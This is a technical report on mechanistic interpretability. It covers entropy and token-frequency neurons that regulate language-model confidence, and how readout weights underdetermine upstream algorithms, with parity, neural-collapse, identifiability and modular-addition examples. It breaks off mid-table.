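Every logit shrinks by the same factor. To halve them, $n$ must be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times as long as $z$.

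Three outputs with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident. Its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which measures how widely the probability is spread, rises from 0.83 to 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three outputs.

Whether this helps depends on which output is right. Language models train on a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the right token. The loss rises from 0.41 to 0.68 if the first output is right, and falls from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third is right. A neuron like this therefore works as a hedge, because it raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it by more when the model is confidently wrong.

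The effect can also go in the opposite direction. In the derivative of the logits given in the previous section, an empty column leaves only the rescaling term, which contains $z \cdot w_j$ (with $z$ now the whole final vector). Raising the activation shrinks the logits if $z \cdot w_j$ is positive and increases them if it is negative, because the neuron then cancels something already in the stream. The sign depends on the input, so we cannot determine it from the readout weights.

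### How researchers found entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues came across these neurons while looking at large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the size of weights, so they expected a neuron with large weights to help the model enough to offset the penalty. In GPT-2 medium, the neuron with the 15th largest weight norm had the smallest variance in its logit effects of any neuron in the model. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values, $\sigma$ and the output's entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the true next token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron.

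A neuron one layer earlier has an output vector that points almost opposite to the entropy neuron's, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation lowers $\sigma$ and the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered entropy, and warned that the mechanism might be more complicated than they had described. A negative $z \cdot w_j$ is one possible cause of these cases.

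Forcing an activation to a high value shows what a neuron can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues therefore set out to test the mechanism with the activations that text produces. To find candidates, they computed

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}\right),$$

where $w$ is a neuron's output vector and $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. The variance ignores any constant added to every logit. They selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that combine a low LogitVar with a large norm.

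They then measured what fraction of a neuron's norm lies in the effective null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^T w \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the last $k$ directions. With 12 directions out of 768, a random vector would have a $\rho$ of about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or one eighth. The six entropy neurons lie almost entirely within the space.

The evidence so far comes from the weights. Stolfo and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with $\sigma$ recomputed, which gives the total effect, and once with $\sigma$ held at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The two effects were about the same for 100 random neurons, but the total effect was much larger for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons,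 the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The quantity $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$ roughly estimates the share of the effect that passes through the normalisation. It isn't an exact share because the direct effect and the rescaling can partly cancel. In GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the highest values of this quantity. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Entropy neurons had a value of about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In those two families, even neurons chosen for their empty columns seem to act more through the columns than through $\sigma$.

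### When entropy neurons fire

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat. During the repeat, the model can copy the earlier text and becomes very confident. One entropy neuron, number 2378 in the last layer, also became much more active. When they capped its activation at its average over the first half of the input, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. On phrases that repeat naturally in web text, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron evidently lowers the model's confidence while it copies.

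Another of the six, number 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this is useful because an early match is weak evidence. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce somebody else. The two neurons have similarly empty columns, so this difference is visible only in their activations.

The signal probably comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled the strongest one by making it attend only to the first token of the text, the average activation of neuron 2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. Most of the signal to this neuron seems to travel through other components between the head and the last layer.

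*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) found the same link when models answer questions about a supplied passage. In three models, disabling the five strongest induction heads typically lowered the activity of the entropy neurons. Ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently made the models more confident, whereas ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer made almost no difference. People use entropy to detect made-up answers, but entropy neurons can make a correct answer copied from the passage look uncertain.

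### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence directly, through their columns. A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency in text. This affects confidence because an uncertain model's output tends to be close to these frequencies.

To identify these neurons, they defined a direction in the space of logits,

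$$v_t = \log p_t - \text{mean}(\log p),$$

where $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$. After ablating a neuron, they restored the logits' original component along $v$ and checked how much of the change in loss disappeared. For the clearest examples in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, it was about 60%.

These columns contain a lot of information, but a reader could still misjudge what the neurons do. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, and this brings the output closer to the token frequency distribution. One would expect the opposite, but the model on average predicts common tokens even more often than they occur, and the neuron corrects this. For example, if one word makes up 80% of a text and another 20%, but the model would give them 90% and 10%, lowering the common word's logit moves the output towards the true frequencies.

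### Models without normalisation

If entropy neurons work through $\sigma$, fixing $\sigma$ should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, created the models needed to test this. In each of the four sizes of GPT-2, they replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, training the model briefly between replacements. As a control, they gave other copies the same amount of extra training but left the normalisation in place. The modified models still worked, with a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model on a filtered set of texts.

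In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons had the highest ratio of weight norm to LogitVar in the original, the control and the version without normalisation. Their output vectors still lay mostly in the effective null space. But the effects of ablating all three were very different:

- In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%.
- In the control, both changes were smaller.
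- In the model without normalisation, neither changed measurably.

This is strong evidence for the mechanism. The small entries left in the neurons' columns barely changed, so if the neurons had acted through them, the effect would have survived. The result also shows how little we can learn from the readout weights here, since nearly identical weights had a clear effect in one model and none in another.

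The control showed a weaker effect, so the extra training accounts for some of the decline. In GPT-2 XL, the largest size, ablating the top three neurons shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

The models without normalisation were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Disabled entropy neurons cannot fully explain this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but their losses still differed by 0.06. Confidence also seems to change before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens to Phi-2 on exam questions. Its accuracy levelled off around layer 26, while the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy grew until layer 28 and then shrank.

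Components other than entropy neurons also affect $\sigma$. Baroni and colleagues compared the direct logit attribution of each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and let $\sigma$ respond. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true change, but were equal in the model without normalisation. They call the second quantity the direct effect, whereas this report defines the direct effect with $\sigma$ held fixed. Some of the 49% may be harmless, because they compared single logits rather than differences between logits.

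### Entropy neurons and copying from context

Since entropy neurons are active during copying, Tighidet and colleagues tested whether these neurons influence which answer a model gives. They used prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can follow the prompt ("Italy"), follow its memory ("France") or say something else. They repeated the prompts with the entropy neurons set to their average activation, and did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons as a control.

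The clearest changes were among answers that had originally matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory. This table shows how many of them switched to the prompt's answer:

| Model | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt. The table supports this for four of the five models, but the effect is small. Across all prompts, ablation changed the source of at most 1% of answers in any model. The evidence that these neurons make a model favour memory over the prompt is weaker. When a model had answered from memory, ablating entropy neurons switched it to the prompt's answer more often than random ablation did in Mistral-7B (2.2% against 0.6%)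 and slightly more often in Phi-1.5, but less often in the other three models.

Rescaling the logits cannot alone explain all of these switches, because the models always output their top-ranked token and rescaling does not change which token that is. GPT-2's normalisation also adds a fixed vector after dividing by $\sigma$, so shrinking the rest of the stream can reorder tokens that are nearly tied. Llama's normalisation adds no such vector, so the changed answers in Llama-3-8B must come from the small entries left in the neurons' columns, which can still change the top token when the leading tokens are nearly tied.

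### What the weights can flag

An empty column shows that a neuron has a small direct effect per unit of activation, but the neuron may still play a large role. A large weight norm combined with a low LogitVar or a high $\rho$ is a useful warning sign of this. If a neuron's weights stay large even though training penalises large weights, the neuron probably does something, and an empty column suggests that it acts through $\sigma$.

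The norm is the less reliable part of this test. Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ have smaller norms than other neurons, so they selected neurons without using the norm. A neuron changes $\sigma$ through its activation multiplied by its output vector, so a neuron with small weights can still have a large effect if its activation is large. The weights also don't show how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation. Researchers established that using ablations with $\sigma$ free and with $\sigma$ fixed, and models in which $\sigma$ is constant.

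Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, changes the model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used the weights alone to test whether entropy neurons were responsible. The researchers selected the ten neurons with the lowest LogitVar from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms. These were largely the same neurons before and after post-training, with similar norms and LogitVar, so the researchers concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that these neurons' output weights did not change much. Post-training also alters earlier layers, which could make the same neurons fire more or less strongly and so change the model's confidence.

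## Why one readout fits many upstream algorithms

Knowing every neuron's direct effect on the output is not enough to determine how the network computed the activations. Two networks can have the same readout weights and the same final activations on every input but run different algorithms, so studying the readout weights more closely cannot settle the question. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several explanations.

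### The basic result

Write $W$ for a network's readout matrix and $h(x)$ for the vector that $W$ acts on when the input is $x$, after any final normalisation. The logits are then $W h(x)$. Suppose that networks A and B have the same $W$, and that $h_A(x) = h_B(x)$ for every input $x$. Then

$$\ell_A(x) = W h_A(x) = W h_B(x) = \ell_B(x).$$

The proof is a single substitution, and it holds however the two networks compute $h$. The direct effects of the final activations are also the same in both networks, because they depend only on $W$ and $h(x)$. So the readout weights and the final activations on every possible input are not enough to tell the two networks apart.

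For any network with finitely many possible inputs, a lookup table that stores the final activation vector for each input could replace all the computation before the readout. The small addition network accepts 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a table of 12,769 vectors would reproduce its final activations without doing any arithmetic.

### Two networks for the parity of three bits

A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. Here are two networks that compute the parity of three bits. In both, each early unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the bits reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

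Network A counts. It has three early units, and $t_k$ outputs 1 when at least $k$ of the bits are 1. Two final units combine them:

$$e = \max(0,\; 1 - t_1 + t_2 - t_3), \qquad o = \max(0,\; t_1 - t_2 + t_3).$$

Network B stores patterns in eight early units, one for each possible input. The unit for 100, for example, has weights 1, −1 and −1 and a threshold of 1, which only the input 100 reaches. The final unit $e$ adds up the four units for even patterns, and $o$ adds up the four for odd patterns.

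In both networks, $h = (e, o)$ is $(1, 0)$ for even inputs and $(0, 1)$ for odd ones. Both use the readout

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows give the logits for "even" and "odd". The right answer is always 4 logits ahead, which gives it a probability of 98.2%.

An ablation can separate them. On the input 100, each network has exactly one active early unit, which is $t_1$ in A and the unit for 100 in B. Setting that unit to zero and running all eight inputs gives these answers:

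| Input | $(e, o)$ before ablation, both networks | Network A without $t_1$ | Network B without the unit for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | (1, 0) | even | even |
| 100 | (0, 1) | even (wrong) | undecided |
| 010, 001 | (0, 1) | even (wrong) | odd |
| 110, 101, 011 | (1, 0) | even | even |
| 111 | (0, 1) | even (wrong) | odd |

Network A now fails on all four odd inputs, because each of them needs $t_1$. Network B fails only on the pattern it lost.

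How well removing a unit distinguishes A from B depends on which unit is removed. Removing $t_3$ from A breaks only the input 111, and so does removing the unit for 111 from B. The networks then differ only in that A's output for 111 strongly favors "even", while B's favors neither answer. Recording the early units would also distinguish the networks, since $t_1$ is active on seven of the eight inputs and each pattern unit on only one. Both methods use evidence from before the final layer.

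### What the readout does constrain

The readout does restrict the final layer. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows for two outputs, the network ranks $a$ above $b$ exactly when

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot h(x) > 0.$$

A network that answers correctly must therefore place every input whose answer is $a$ on the positive side of this boundary, for each rival answer $b$. The upstream computation has to make the answers linearly readable in the directions that $W$ specifies.

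A linear readout cannot compute the parity of three bits directly from the raw bits. Any linear score $c + a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + a_3 x_3$ has the same total, $4c + 2(a_1 + a_2 + a_3)$, over the four even inputs as over the four odd ones, so it cannot be positive on every odd input and negative on every even one. If a linear readout gives the right parity, some earlier step must be nonlinear, but that step could be a count or a comparison with stored patterns.

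Several results suggest that the directions in $W$ follow largely from the labels, the loss function and the output probabilities, so they may be weak evidence about the earlier steps.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, covering three architectures, seven datasets and a range of learning rates. Every class had the same number of images, and training continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set. The last layers all moved towards the same arrangement:

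- The final vectors of all images in a class converged to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, converged to equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. This shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
- The rows of the readout converged to the class means, up to scale.
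- The network's choice converged to the class with the nearest mean.

For two classes, the simplex is a pair of opposite vectors, and for three it is the corners of an equilateral triangle. Both parity networks satisfy all four conditions exactly. Their final vectors don't vary within a class, and the centred class means $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ are opposite and proportional to the rows of $W$. A network can therefore show perfect neural collapse whether it computes parity by counting or by using stored patterns.

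The usual explanation of collapse leaves out the upstream computation altogether. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced a model in which the final vector of each training example is a free variable, which the optimiser can put anywhere. Leaving out constant terms in the readout, and writing $y_i$ for the label of example $i$, the version with weight decay is

$$\min_{W,\,h_1,\ldots,h_N} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}(W h_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i \rVert^2.$$

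This problem includes the labels but not the inputs, on the grounds that large networks are flexible enough to produce almost any final vectors. Zhu, Ding and colleagues proved in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) that with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers), balanced classes and at least as many dimensions as classes, every global minimum is a simplex. Every other point where the gradient vanishes has a direction along which the loss decreases, so standard training methods do not get stuck there.

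In one experiment, researchers fixed the readout of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to a simplex before training and never updated it. They also reduced the final vector to one dimension per class. The network performed about as well as one with an ordinary readout and used over 20% less memory. Because training never changed the readout, its weights cannot contain information about what the earlier layers learned.

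Critics objected that free variables are too simple a stand-in for a real network, whose weights and data limit the final vectors it can produce. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) partly answered this objection in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They proved that when deep ResNets and transformers reach the lowest possible regularised loss, their last layers are approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves with depth. The proof assumes that classes are balanced and that identical inputs always have the same label. For blocks with two weight matrices, as in standard transformers, it also requires the regularisation strength to approach zero. The result applies only to networks at the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach.

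The same words can continue in many ways, so language models violate the labelling assumption, and there is no reason to expect their readouts to form a simplex. Collapse can also fail on new data, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) demonstrates for ResNet18 on test images. The paper also describes settings in which more collapse on the training set coincided with worse test performance.

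### Linear identifiability

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a different theorem, for models in which the logit for output $y$ is $g(y) \cdot f(x)$. In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final vector and $g(y)$ is a row of the unembedding matrix. Under the theorem, two such models with the same output probabilities have the same final vectors, up to an invertible linear map.

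The proof starts from the log-odds of two outputs:

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big) \cdot f(x).$$

If a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, then its log-odds are the same too. Suppose that the final vectors have $M$ coordinates. Choose $M$ pairs of outputs and make the difference vectors $g(a) - g(b)$ the rows of a matrix $D$. Do the same for the second model to get $D'$. Then $D f(x) = D' f'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

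$$f'(x) = D'^{-1} D\, f(x)$$

for every input, with the same matrix each time. A similar argument covers $g$.

The theorem has three conditions: the probabilities must match exactly on every input, the final vectors must have the same number of coordinates, and the difference vectors must span the whole space, which takes at least $M + 1$ outputs. GPT-2 Small has far more outputs than coordinates, but the small addition network has only 113 outputs for 128 coordinates.

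The theorem does not involve the upstream algorithm. When its conditions hold, networks with identical outputs have equivalent readouts, whether they compute those outputs by counting, by lookup or in some other way. The output probabilities determine everything about such a readout except the choice of coordinates. That choice could still carry information, since individual neurons define a particular set of coordinates.

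Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the conditions on spanning and on the number of coordinates. Two models with the same probabilities then match, up to a linear map, only on the part of the final vector that affects the outputs. For the parity networks, this part is the single number $o - e$. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none. In one familiar pattern of this type, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Where the conditions hold, finding such a pattern gives information about the distribution the model learned, but not about how this model computes it.

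Exact equality of output probabilities is a demanding condition, and near equality does not guarantee that a linear map relates two models' final vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* In their construction, all the output vectors $g(y)$ have the same length. A second model assigns the same vectors to different outputs, and each input's final vector moves with the output vector of its top answer. When the output vectors are very long, both models give nearly all the probability to the same answer, so their probabilities nearly match. But for some reassignments, no linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's. The models rank the wrong answers differently, but those answers have so little probability that the difference barely affects the output distribution. Nielsen and colleagues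 also found image classifiers that performed similarly but had substantially different final vectors.

Other evidence suggests that models are often close to the ideal case. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the definitions to allow a margin of error and reports near-identifiability in experiments on off-the-shelf pretrained models. A difference between two readouts could come from how the models rank unlikely answers, so it isn't by itself a sign of different algorithms.

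### Whether training narrows the choice

Networks A and B are hand-built, whereas real networks come from training, which may strongly favour one algorithm. For 30 bits, network A would need 30 early units and network B more than a billion, so nobody would expect to find B in a trained network. Bayes' rule shows where this objection has force:

$$\frac{P(A \mid W)}{P(B \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid A)}{P(W \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

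Here $P(A)$ is the probability that training produces algorithm A, and $P(W \mid A)$ is the probability of the readout given that algorithm. If both algorithms lead to the same readout, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the readout provides no evidence for either. We could still be confident that the network runs A, but only because of what we know about training.

The best theoretical support for this objection comes from Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They wanted to explain why networks trained on modular addition keep arriving at a Fourier-based method. They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds

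$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

to the logit for answer $c$ when the inputs are $a$ and $b$. The vectors $u$ and $v$ hold the neuron's input weights, and $w$ is its readout column. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, on the input where this gap is smallest, with the overall size of the weights held fixed.

They proved that in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron has a single frequency $\zeta$:

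$$u_a = \lambda\cos\!\big(\theta_u + \tfrac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\big), \quad v_b = \lambda\cos\!\big(\theta_v + \tfrac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\big), \quad w_c = \lambda\cos\!\big(\theta_w + \tfrac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\big),$$

with $\theta_u + \theta_v = \theta_w$. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron. This is a real inference from readout to upstream weights: a neuron's column reveals the frequency of its input weights and the sum of their phases, though not the individual phases.

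The theorem assumes a squared activation, a prime modulus $p > 2$, at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and training on every pair of inputs. It also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. According to an earlier theorem, the networks with the lowest regularised loss approach the maximum margin as regularisation approaches zero. Training is not guaranteed to find those networks, but it came close in Morwani and colleagues' experiments. In networks that met the assumptions, almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and in networks with ordinary neurons and ordinary weight decay, the share was around 90%. Networks whose weights are not concentrated on a few frequencies can also get every sum right, but their margins are smaller.

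They proved a similar result for parity, with bits written as 1 and −1. For three bits and neurons that cube their input, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network gives the three bits weights of equal size. Four neurons are enough. Each adds the bits with its own pattern of signs and cubes the total. When the readout adds the four cubes, everything cancels except a multiple of the parity, $x_1 x_2 x_3$. This algorithm differs from both A and B, yet its readout columns also have the form $(c, -c)$. So training can strongly favour one algorithm, but which one depends on the type of neuron and can't be determined from the readout.

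Two papers from 2026 test how far this bias extends. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (August 2026), Memana answered the open question of whether training a network with only one ordinary neuron always drives an initially active neuron towards a single frequency. Memana proved that for every prime $p \geq 5$, training fails to do so with positive probability. In the basic construction, the neuron starts active on just one pair of inputs, training switches it off, and its weights then stay frozen. Each frequency holds $2/(p-1)$ of the energy in those weights, which is less than 2% when $p$ is 113. In a stronger version, the neuron stays active but memorises a single sum.

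This counterexample is consistent with the theorem of Morwani and colleagues. Memana notes that one neuron falls far short of the theorem's width condition and cannot solve the task. The counterexample also uses no weight decay, and random starting weights rarely leave a neuron active on exactly one pair when $p$ is large. The counterexample shows that gradient descent on modular addition does not by itself produce single-frequency neurons, so the theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions.

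Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31, and varied the learning rule, which determines how errors change the weights. Some rules led to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right. Every network that grokked had learned the same Fourier-based algorithm.

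This is good evidence for the training-bias objection, but it has limits. Several learning rules, including one that sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights, produced networks that fitted the training examples but stayed near zero accuracy on new ones. The preference for the Fourier method therefore applies to networks that generalise, and finding out whether a network generalises requires testing it. Other training set-ups have produced two distinct Fourier mechanisms for this task, nicknamed Clock and Pizza.

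The learning rule also changed how many neurons carried out the algorithm. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received a signal of equal size, the figure rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The many nearly unused neurons in the first network were therefore partly an effect of the optimiser, and they don't show that the algorithm needs only a few neurons.

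For modular addition, a network that generalises and has a periodic readout probably uses some form of the Fourier method. Researchers know this from theorems about training and from looking inside many such networks. Those theorems cover small networks on algebraic tasks, so they lend little support to the same kind of inference about a language model.

### Several explanations of one network

The ablation in the parity example worked because there were only two candidate explanations. With a real network, researchers have every weight and can run any intervention, but the list of candidates is open-ended. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests would rule out all but one explanation, using networks small enough to check the candidates exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed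 XOR, which is the parity of two bits.

They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers when run alone, and found 85. They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the gates matched the neurons' activations. On average, about 536 different assignments worked for each circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for ways to place each algorithm's steps in the network. They tested each placement by patching activations and checking whether the output changed as it would if the algorithm ran there. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

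As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Here the tests accept many descriptions of one network, whereas A and B are two networks with different mechanisms. This is partly due to the tests themselves. Running a circuit alone shows that it is sufficient for the right answers, but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, but doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. Measurement choices add to the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible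 choices in circuit analysis and concluded that the evidence for particular circuits does not hold up when those choices change.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three pretrained language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Each question took two steps. In one, the model had to get from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, "Scar". For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asked only for the first step. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one ("Scar") to the intermediate one ("Simba"), while patching 12 random neurons never did.

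Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes just one was. In some cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower.

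A claim that "these neurons" produce an answer may be true of several separate sets, even if the model contains only one algorithm. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so when the original answer had only a small lead, either half of a single mechanism could be enough to overturn it.

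## Modular addition: one readout, several accounts of the computation

Modular addition is a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, partly because a researcher can run a small network on every possible input. Several published accounts of how networks do modular addition describe the readout weights in largely the same way but differ on the steps before the readout.

### Ten waves in the readout matrix

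Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each column of $W_L$ in the small addition network. The transform rewrites a column's 113 numbers as a sum of waves. The wave with frequency $k$ goes through $k$ full cycles as the answer $c$ runs through its 113 values, so its angle grows by $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ at each step. An arbitrary column could need all 56 frequencies. These columns need only 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

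$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \mathbf{cos}_k\, u_k^T + \mathbf{sin}_k\, v_k^T.$$

Here $\mathbf{cos}_k$ lists the 113 values of $\cos(w_k c)$, and $u_k$ gives the amount of that wave in each of the 512 neurons' columns of $W_L$. The vectors $\mathbf{sin}_k$ and $v_k$ are defined the same way for the sine. The five frequencies give ten waves, two per frequency, so $W_L$ is approximately rank 10 and every column is close to a mixture of the same ten waves. The difference between $W_L$ and the formula has a norm under 0.55% of the norm of $W_L$.

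This result comes from the readout weights alone, and it has a useful consequence. If $m$ is the vector of activations, and $U_k = u_k \cdot m$ and $V_k = v_k \cdot m$, the MLP adds approximately

$$\sum_k U_k \cos(w_k c) + V_k \sin(w_k c)$$

to the logit for answer $c$. Ten numbers therefore determine nearly everything the MLP contributes to the 113 logits, whatever happens upstream.

The matrix does not determine those ten numbers. They could be $U_k = \cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $V_k = \sin(w_k(a+b))$, in which case the two terms combine into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest at the right answer. But multiplying $U_k$ and $V_k$ by the same positive factor, which can depend on $a$ and $b$, would leave the peak in the same place.

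### What activations and ablations added

Nanda and colleagues had to run the network to find out what the ten numbers are. Over all pairs of inputs, each number was close to a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, which explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of its variance. A weighted sum of the five functions $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance of the logits. The other 5% seems to be noise, since replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

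They also tested whether the network relies on the ten directions in activation space defined by the columns $u_k$ and $v_k$. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits also seriously harmed performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

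These interventions confirm that the ten waves in $W_L$ carry the network's answer. But they all act on the MLP's activations or on the logits, and by then the network has already turned two separate numbers into a function of their sum. They can't show how it did so. Nanda and colleagues proposed that the attention and MLP layers use identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

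which require the network to multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. They had some evidence for this from earlier in the network, where two of the four attention heads approximately compute products of this kind.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a network can do without the multiplication. They called the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, because it adds numbers by adding angles. For one frequency $w$, it works as follows:

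1. Place $a$ and $b$ on a circle, at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. Multiply and combine the coordinates to get the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles, $(\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$.
3. For each answer $c$, take the dot product of this point with $(\cos wc, \sin wc)$. The result is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The alternative, the Pizza, works inside the circle:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle as before.
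2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ times $(\cos(w(a+b)/2), \sin(w(a+b)/2))$.
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its length. This gives $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ times $(\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$.
4. For each answer $c$, take the dot product with $(\cos wc, \sin wc)$. The result is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

On an ordinary clock face, $p = 12$ and each hour is 30°. Both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 equal 1:

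| | 10 + 3 | 7 + 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two numbers | 300° and 90° | 210° and 180° |
| Sum of the angles | 390°, or 30° | 390°, or 30° |
| Clock's logit for the answer 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint | (0.25, 0.07) | (−0.93, −0.25) |
| Angle of the midpoint | 15° | 195° |
| Doubled angle | 30° | 390°, or 30° |
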